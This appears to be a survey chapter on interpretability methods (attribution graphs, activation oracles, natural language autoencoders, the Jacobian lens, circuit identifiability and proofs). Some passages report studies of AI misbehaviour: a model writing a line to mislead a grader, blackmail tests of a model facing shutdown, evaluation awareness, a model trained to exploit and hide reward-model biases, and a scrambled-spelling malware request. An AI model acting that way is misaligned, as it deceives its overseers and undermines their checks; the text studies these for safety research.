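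The model was asked how it got 95, and it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the wording of the question had not made the model switch to carrying. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step somewhere in the model. But the experiments show that the answer depends on an estimate of size that the model's explanation omits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

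### What the graphs leave out

These examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Tracing is incomplete partly because no arrows lead into the error terms, so it stops there. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, paths that began at the words of the prompt accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output, and paths that began at error terms accounted for the other 39 per cent. The share from error terms can be much higher on unusual text. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could see features related to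 refusal later in the text, but couldn't trace what had activated them.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that comes after the label "(B)", without showing how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". The same problem could easily arise with a loan application, where much of the decision may consist of attending to the missed payment instead of the steady income.

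The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that by default lead it to decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. It correctly answers that Michael Jordan played basketball partly because the features for declining are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without a similar comparison, a graph of the bank's refusal could miss a suppressed feature that would otherwise have led to approval.

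Tracing an answer is also laborious. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. Each graph of a circuit explains only one output token. At two hours per graph, tracing every token in a 1,000-token chain of thought would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

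### Automating the work

Later work has mainly made tracing less laborious. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits in models whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then replicated and extended the method and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the labeling and grouping of features, which can take people one to two hours per graph. They used the language model GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

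The automatic groups were compared with groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given the description of a group and had to pick the one feature in a list of ten that belonged to it. It chose correctly 81 per cent of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 67 per cent for human groups. In another test, which used passages of text, both kinds of group scored about 82 per cent. Language models both wrote the descriptions and took the tests, so the scores may favour groups that are easy for language models to interpret.

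Patel and colleagues also traced 100 questions like the Dallas one in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with US states or countries as the intermediate step. The automatic method found a group for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. The correct answer became less likely when they suppressed that group and more likely when they strengthened it. This is much broader evidence for the two-step route than one prompt in one model. However, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known steps in arithmetic.

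Labels that take little effort to produce also let researchers search for mechanisms they didn't expect. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model select ten for people to review. Two were interesting. In one, the text broke off after "the highway begins to follow the North", and the model under study predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Apparently, it had predicted "Fork" as part of a river's name. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so these results don't show how often graphs are informative.

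In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built graphs from ordinary neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They automatically grouped neurons by which input words activated them and which output tokens they promoted, then had language models describe the groups. They tested the descriptions by using them to predict those effects. On questions about state capitals, predictions from automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the actual effects of the input words, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. For the effects on output tokens, the correlations were 0.81 for automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human ones. The method also found groups of neurons through which a prompt got the model to give harmful medical advice.

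Because these graphs use the model's own neurons, they don't need a trained replacement or the error terms that correct it. Arora and colleagues cite their earlier finding that circuits of neurons need about as few parts as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but in Anthropic's comparison, neurons performed clearly worse than trained features. The two groups calculated contributions differently and tested different models, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole disagreement.

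Neither change explains why the model attends where it does. The method of Arora and colleagues doesn't trace effects that pass through the attention weights, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) also keeps attention fixed. Anthropic estimated that about one prompt in four gives satisfying insight. These studies don't repeat that estimate, so they show that graphs have become easier to read, but not that a larger share of them is worth reading.

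### Why one graph is not a rule

A graph that is correct for one prompt can be wrong for the next. Suppose a feature for credit risk activates when its input exceeds 2. For one customer, it receives 1.2 from the missed payment and 0.9 from the debts, a total of 2.1, so it is active and contributes to the refusal. Another customer has the same missed payment but slightly lower debts, which contribute 0.7. The total is 1.9, so the feature is inactive and disappears from the graph. The model may still refuse this customer, but for other reasons. The attention weights and error terms also differ between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected copy to an approximation that matches a function around one point and diverges further away. A gradient at one input can mislead for the same reason.

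The circuit for choosing between names had broader support, because Wang and colleagues tested it on many sentences built from 15 templates. The circuit relies on detecting which name is repeated, so they expected the model to do worse when both names occurred twice. When they added "Mary had a good day" to create such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases instead of 0.7 per cent. The circuit had helped them predict this failure, but some heads now attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis didn't cover.

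Similar answers can also involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The general description was similar each time, but a list of features from one graph would not have matched the others.

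A description of the steps behind one answer may not apply to other answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the replacement model lacked features for the words planned in the other poems, or Claude doesn't always plan.

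Some connections between features stay the same on every prompt, and studying them is one way to look for a general rule. But millions of features write to and read from the same lists of numbers, so their directions overlap. As a result, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect on any real answer. Giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together removes much of this interference, but it can also hide cases where one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active.

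Addition was easier because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record exactly when each feature was active. Most of the connections between the features for addition then made sense. Before this check, the researchers had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. The correct label also helped explain why the feature was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

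Nobody can list every possible loan application, so to turn a graph of one refusal into a rule, researchers would have to trace many refusals and approvals, propose a mechanism common to them, and test it on applications they had not traced.

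## Can a network's internal states be translated into plain language?

Tracing a circuit takes hours because people have to interpret many features and work out how they connect. It would be quicker to translate the activations at one token directly into words, for example at the last token before the bank's model writes "refuse". Researchers have trained language models to write such translations. They can also calculate a list of words from the activations without training anything. Both kinds of output are easy to read but much harder to check for accuracy.

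### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) made theirs by further training a copy of the model under study. The researcher writes a question, such as "Does the model consider this customer a risk?", and adds placeholder tokens. A program inserts the saved activations at the placeholders, and the oracle writes an answer.

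Researchers train the oracle on questions about activations, and they need to know the answers in advance. Some questions come from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. For example, if a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the correct description of the assistant's next reply mentions such a paradox. Researchers also train the oracle to answer yes-or-no questions and to predict the text before or after the activations.

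Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on a model that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The researchers knew the word, so they could tell when an oracle got it wrong. Nobody knows the correct answer for the bank's refusal, so a researcher must assume that an oracle that does well on known answers also does well on unknown ones.

That assumption is doubtful, because an oracle can answer correctly without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text. In the bank's case, it might recover the words "missed a payment" and reply that the model considers the customer a risk, which anyone could guess from reading the application. One check is to give an ordinary language model the application and the same question. If the ordinary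 model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's success isn't evidence that it detected the bank model's own assessment.

The wording of a question also matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that simple rewordings shifted the scores of oracles trained by Anthropic's researchers by up to 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a reason about memorable brand names. Some others ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. The oracles learned question answering from a single, narrow dataset, which probably made the errors worse.

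Oracles may also favour whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the results. This corrects for a preference for one position, but it doesn't help when the oracle fails to detect the concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what the activations contain and what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Even if an oracle reports that the address played no part, the inspector can't rule out that it did.

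### Rebuilding the activations from the text

Anthropic's researchers test whether a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild the activation. They explain that nobody can check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the list of activations h from one token and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average squared error

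L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from the correct activations, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, as descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstruction's error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activations. If L₀ is 1 and L is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

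The two copies could develop a private code that allows good reconstructions from meaningless descriptions. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. To test the finished autoencoders for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

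The summaries are another problem because Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text alone, under an instruction to identify what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser therefore began by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mainly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant.

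### Changing the description to change the answer

A description is more credible if editing it has the expected effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, using the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had ended with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations at that token. When the change was strong enough, no couplets ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

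Adding activations derived from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". In another experiment, the edit didn't name the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction specified a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change to the activations. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

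The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from real training in which the model used a macro, a short name that stands for a longer piece of code, despite instructions not to. It also put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing of the kind. This fits what the model did, but a person who read the instructions and the script might suspect the same motive. The experiment with rewards and penalties shows that such descriptions can identify a cause, but it used a different model and a much simpler task.

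Descriptions can also lead to evidence that researchers can check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

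### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

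The researchers looked for ways to identify the false claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, though a verbaliser with a fixed bias could repeat the same mistake at every token. These tests cover only claims about the text, and nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

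To test claims of that kind, the researchers studied whether the model recognises that it is being tested. This matters to developers because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. The researchers changed how likely the model was to recognise a test, then checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as positive if the description of any token referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 responses were positive, and in both the descriptions were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it, though some differences were within the noise.

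These results suggest that the descriptions reflect something real, but the rates aren't reliable as absolute figures. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, statements that it was being tested appeared more often in the model's own writing than in the descriptions. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test.

Asking the model afterwards whether it had recognised a test would take much less effort than using a verbaliser, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model could then reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, or it could lie. They speculate that a verbaliser has less opportunity to add conclusions of its own because it receives only one token's activations. They concede that it could still do so, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a particular statement. A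 researcher who uses a verbaliser is therefore relying on another unexplained network.

An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it can be to tell where the information in a description comes from. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents using a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the model's training data, and some descriptions even named the study. The autoencoder's own training text didn't mention the study, so the method can identify things outside that text. But the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its parameters already contained information about the study. It could have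 detected only a vague trace in the activations and supplied the name itself. The activations probably mattered too, because autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### Calculating a list of words

The Jacobian lens avoids an interpreter with knowledge of its own. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how changes in a layer's activations affect the words the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 texts:

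J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. J_ℓ is a table of average rates of change. Researchers multiply a new list of activations by this table, then apply the model's usual last step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They read the tokens with the highest scores.

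The average matters because activations can have different effects in different texts. If a small change raises the score for "spider" at rates of 3 and 1 in two texts and lowers it at a rate of 1 in a third, the average rate is 1. The lens therefore shows which words the activations tend to promote across many situations, even if the model isn't about to write them.

An older method, the tuned lens, trains a simple translation at each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens first gave "color" and then "Mars". A method trained to predict the answer can therefore fail to show how the model reached it.

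### Replacing a spider with an ant

Each word in the lens has a vector, a direction in the activations that promotes that word on average. To test whether these directions matter, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two of them. If the activations contain an amount a of the "spider" vector v_s and an amount b of the "ant" vector v_t, the new activations are

h′ = h + (b − a)v_s + (a − b)v_t

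With a = 3 and b = 0.5, the model now has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

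The "ant" vector might partly encode the answer "6", in which case the swap would be little evidence of intermediate steps. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

The same vector also worked for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. The model may represent those concepts in some other way.

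Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for all the activations that a few of these vectors can produce when added together in positive amounts, usually no more than 25 vectors. To find out whether the J-space has a special role, they built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then made swaps using each part separately:

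| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item the model had chosen | Questions with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, success meant that the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the other task, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

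The part inside the J-space produced most of the effect, although it was only about 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15 per cent in the questions with a hidden step. The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions that make the model write particular words. The questions with a hidden step are better evidence, since nothing in the lens's definition requires the vector for a country to change an answer about its capital. The result in the last row suggests that the part outside the J-space works mostly by causing later layers to put the concept into the J-space.

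These figures also show a weakness in the score for natural language autoencoders. A reconstruction that explains 70 per cent of the variance could still miss a small part of the activations that determines the answer, and an accurate description might cover mostly information that has no effect on the answer.

### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. Much of the rest concerns grammar and other routine information. Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, while most processing happens outside awareness. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene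 and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they note that Anthropic revised its paper partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word appears in it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by a question, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so a word in the lens, like information found by a probe, may have no effect on the answer.

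Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. The model also became much worse at translating and summarising, but its performance hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning.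 Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is therefore rather broad.

The lens can still reveal reasoning that affects behaviour. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". In 71 per cent of runs without any changes, the model wrote that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the model wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though in most runs after the removal it still refused on ethical grounds.

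Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some lists of words make no sense to them, and that the lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it appeared only as "black". They extended the lens to longer words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word, but this version, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer instead of the steps before it. A list also omits the relations between its words. If "address", "risk" and "debt" appeared before the bank's refusal, an inspector couldn't tell whether the model had linked the risk to the address or to the debt.

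They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so routine that it no longer passes through the J-space. If training had made the bank's model automatically refuse customers from one district, the address could determine the answer without appearing in the lens.

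## Can an explanation of a network be shown to be correct?

Explanations of a network, such as circuits, feature labels and translated activations, can pass tests. Researchers usually test an explanation by changing the part of the network it describes and checking whether the network's answer changes as predicted. Passing is evidence for the explanation, but other explanations might also pass the same test.

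### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed the "exclusive or" (XOR) of its inputs, outputting 1 if exactly one input was 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right outputs on their own. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

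Redundancy is one reason a network can contain several circuits for the same task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, also by Méloux and colleagues, gives the example of a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If either neuron is switched off, the other still gives the right output. In the bank's model, X could be a missed payment and the output a refusal. One researcher could then report that A causes the refusal, and another that B does.

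Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, develops criteria for judging explanations, including simplicity. In this example, the circuits with only A and only B are equally simple, and choosing by simplicity rejects the circuit with both neurons, which is the only one that describes the whole network. More experiments can rule out the two smaller circuits. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish them.

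Labels multiply for a different reason. Suppose that in an XOR network, neuron P is 1 if at least one input is 1, and neuron Q is 1 only if both are:

| Inputs that are 1 | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The labels "P and not Q" and "P differs from Q" both fit the output neuron, because they disagree only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which never happens. Some of the labellings that Méloux and colleagues list for a similar network differ only in this way, so the total of 45,500 overstates the practical problem. Differences between circuits matter more, because they lead to different conclusions about which neurons an engineer would have to change.

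The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. To test a match, they applied activation patching to those neurons, made the same swap in the algorithm and compared the two outputs. Two yes-or-no inputs allow four combinations, so there are 16 pairs of runs to try. The researchers tested two algorithms on the first XOR network. Both matched it on every pair, in a total of 159 different places. In the similar network, the test excluded 52 of 56 possible formulas for XOR, but the other 4 all matched perfectly.

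Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on up to four tasks at once lowered the number, presumably because less of the network was spare. A language model performs far more tasks than that, so it may have fewer alternatives for each one, but nobody can list its circuits to check. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), different ways of doing the analysis can produce several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also show that language models contain redundancy.

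Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict the bank's decisions could likewise accept any explanation that predicts them well. But an engineer who wants to stop the model from using addresses has to find every way that addresses affect the answer.

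Training can also produce equally accurate networks that work differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that two such models can have contradictory explanations for their outputs on the same input. If nearly all the indebted customers in the bank's records lived in one district, one training run could produce a network that relies on debts, and another a network that relies on addresses. Each explanation would be correct for its own network. If the bank retrained its model, the reason for a refusal could change without any change in the model's accuracy.

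### Networks that have learned nothing

An explanation may also describe something that isn't in the network. Sparse autoencoders, for example, can produce convincing labels from a network with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with results from null models, which are networks that lack whatever the explanation describes. The simplest null model has the same design as the real network but random parameters.

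A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B null models, then counts the number n of null models that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, p is 10/101, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none does as well, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

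Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the model's activations. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Even the random versions preserve information about the words, so a probe can still learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. BERT may have learned something about sentiment, but this experiment can't separate what it learned from what was already in the words. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, they did significantly better than probes trained on the random versions, but only at BERT's middle layers.

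Another test produced stronger evidence of learning. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time, their null models kept the trained table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and only the layers after it were random. Probes using the table alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. With random layers after the table, this fell to about 38 per cent. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers, so training had made the geographical information in the layers easier to read. If the table had also been random, the comparison would have tested the whole model instead of what the layers add.

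These checks take little compute because most of them require no new training, but they are only a minimum standard. A finding that beats random networks depends on something the network learned, but it may still be one of many explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues therefore also want researchers to state how much a result varies between samples and to report all the explanations when several fit equally well. Collecting more data reduces the variation, but it wouldn't help a researcher choose between neurons A and B in the earlier example.

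### The cost of searching for circuits

Even if a network has many circuits, a researcher could still look for the smallest one. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 2^144 possible subsets, a number with 44 digits. Nobody can test them all, so finding the smallest circuit would require a method that doesn't check every subset, if one exists.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable, meaning that no method can solve them efficiently for every network unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. Some versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

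Finding the smallest circuit that always agrees with a network can be as hard as solving a logic problem. For inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if both x and y are 1, so it acts as "and". A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not". These two operations can build any logical formula, so we can turn a formula into a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If no input makes the formula true, the smallest circuit that always agrees with the network is an empty one that outputs 0. Otherwise, the empty circuit is wrong for at least one input. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore also determine whether any given formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly for all formulas. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes 2^100 runs, or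 about 10^30.

The proof applies to the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a network trained on loan applications is unlikely to encode such a hard satisfiability problem. Software already solves many large satisfiability problems from industry, because they have regularities that the hardest cases lack. Trained networks may also have helpful regularities, but nobody has proved that they do.

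Researchers can also check a weaker claim, such as that a circuit agrees with the network on 1,000 chosen texts, just by running both on those texts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows with L(L − 1), where L is the number of places in the network that the researcher includes. Going from 10 places to 20 raises this figure from 90 to 380, while the number of possible subsets of those places rises from about 1,000 to about a million. If the usual assumptions hold, however, no method this fast can always find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead gives provable guarantees for the circuits that an automatic search finds.

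### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the models are. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

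The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number normally gets the highest score.

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The most direct proof is to run the transformer on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. This takes about 2^47 operations, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of runs by 64.

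A much shorter proof relies on the fact that attention computes weighted averages. Take the sequence 50, 12, 7, 30. Gross and colleagues prove that the transformer must get this sequence right if it gets certain simpler ones right, such as 50, 12, 12, 30. The simpler sequences have the same largest and last numbers but contain at most one of 12 and 7. Checking only these simpler sequences takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer. Any sequence that can't be shown to have a right answer is counted as wrong, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

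To shorten the proof further, the researchers checked parts of the calculation separately and assumed the worst about how they combine. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts, f and g, which both depend on the same number in the sequence. If f is 5 and g is 1 for one value of that number, and f is 1 and g is 5 for another, the lead is 6 in both cases. A proof that uses the lowest value of each part separately guarantees a lead of only 1 + 1 = 2. If some other part of the transformer can reduce the lead by 3, this proof can no longer show that the answer is right, although the true lead is still 3.

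Gross and colleagues recovered much of this loss by averaging g for each value of the shared number and adding that average to f before looking for the minimum. In the example, g depends only on the shared number, so this gives the true minimum of 6. The trick works well when a part of the transformer varies strongly with one number and only slightly with another, and researchers who know how the transformer works can tell where to use it.

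| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also check parts separately, with averages | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |

With this method, a mistaken explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but can't lead to a false one, because the proof assumes the worst about everything it leaves out. The guaranteed accuracy therefore also measures how faithful the explanation is. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplified description fitted the transformer more closely.

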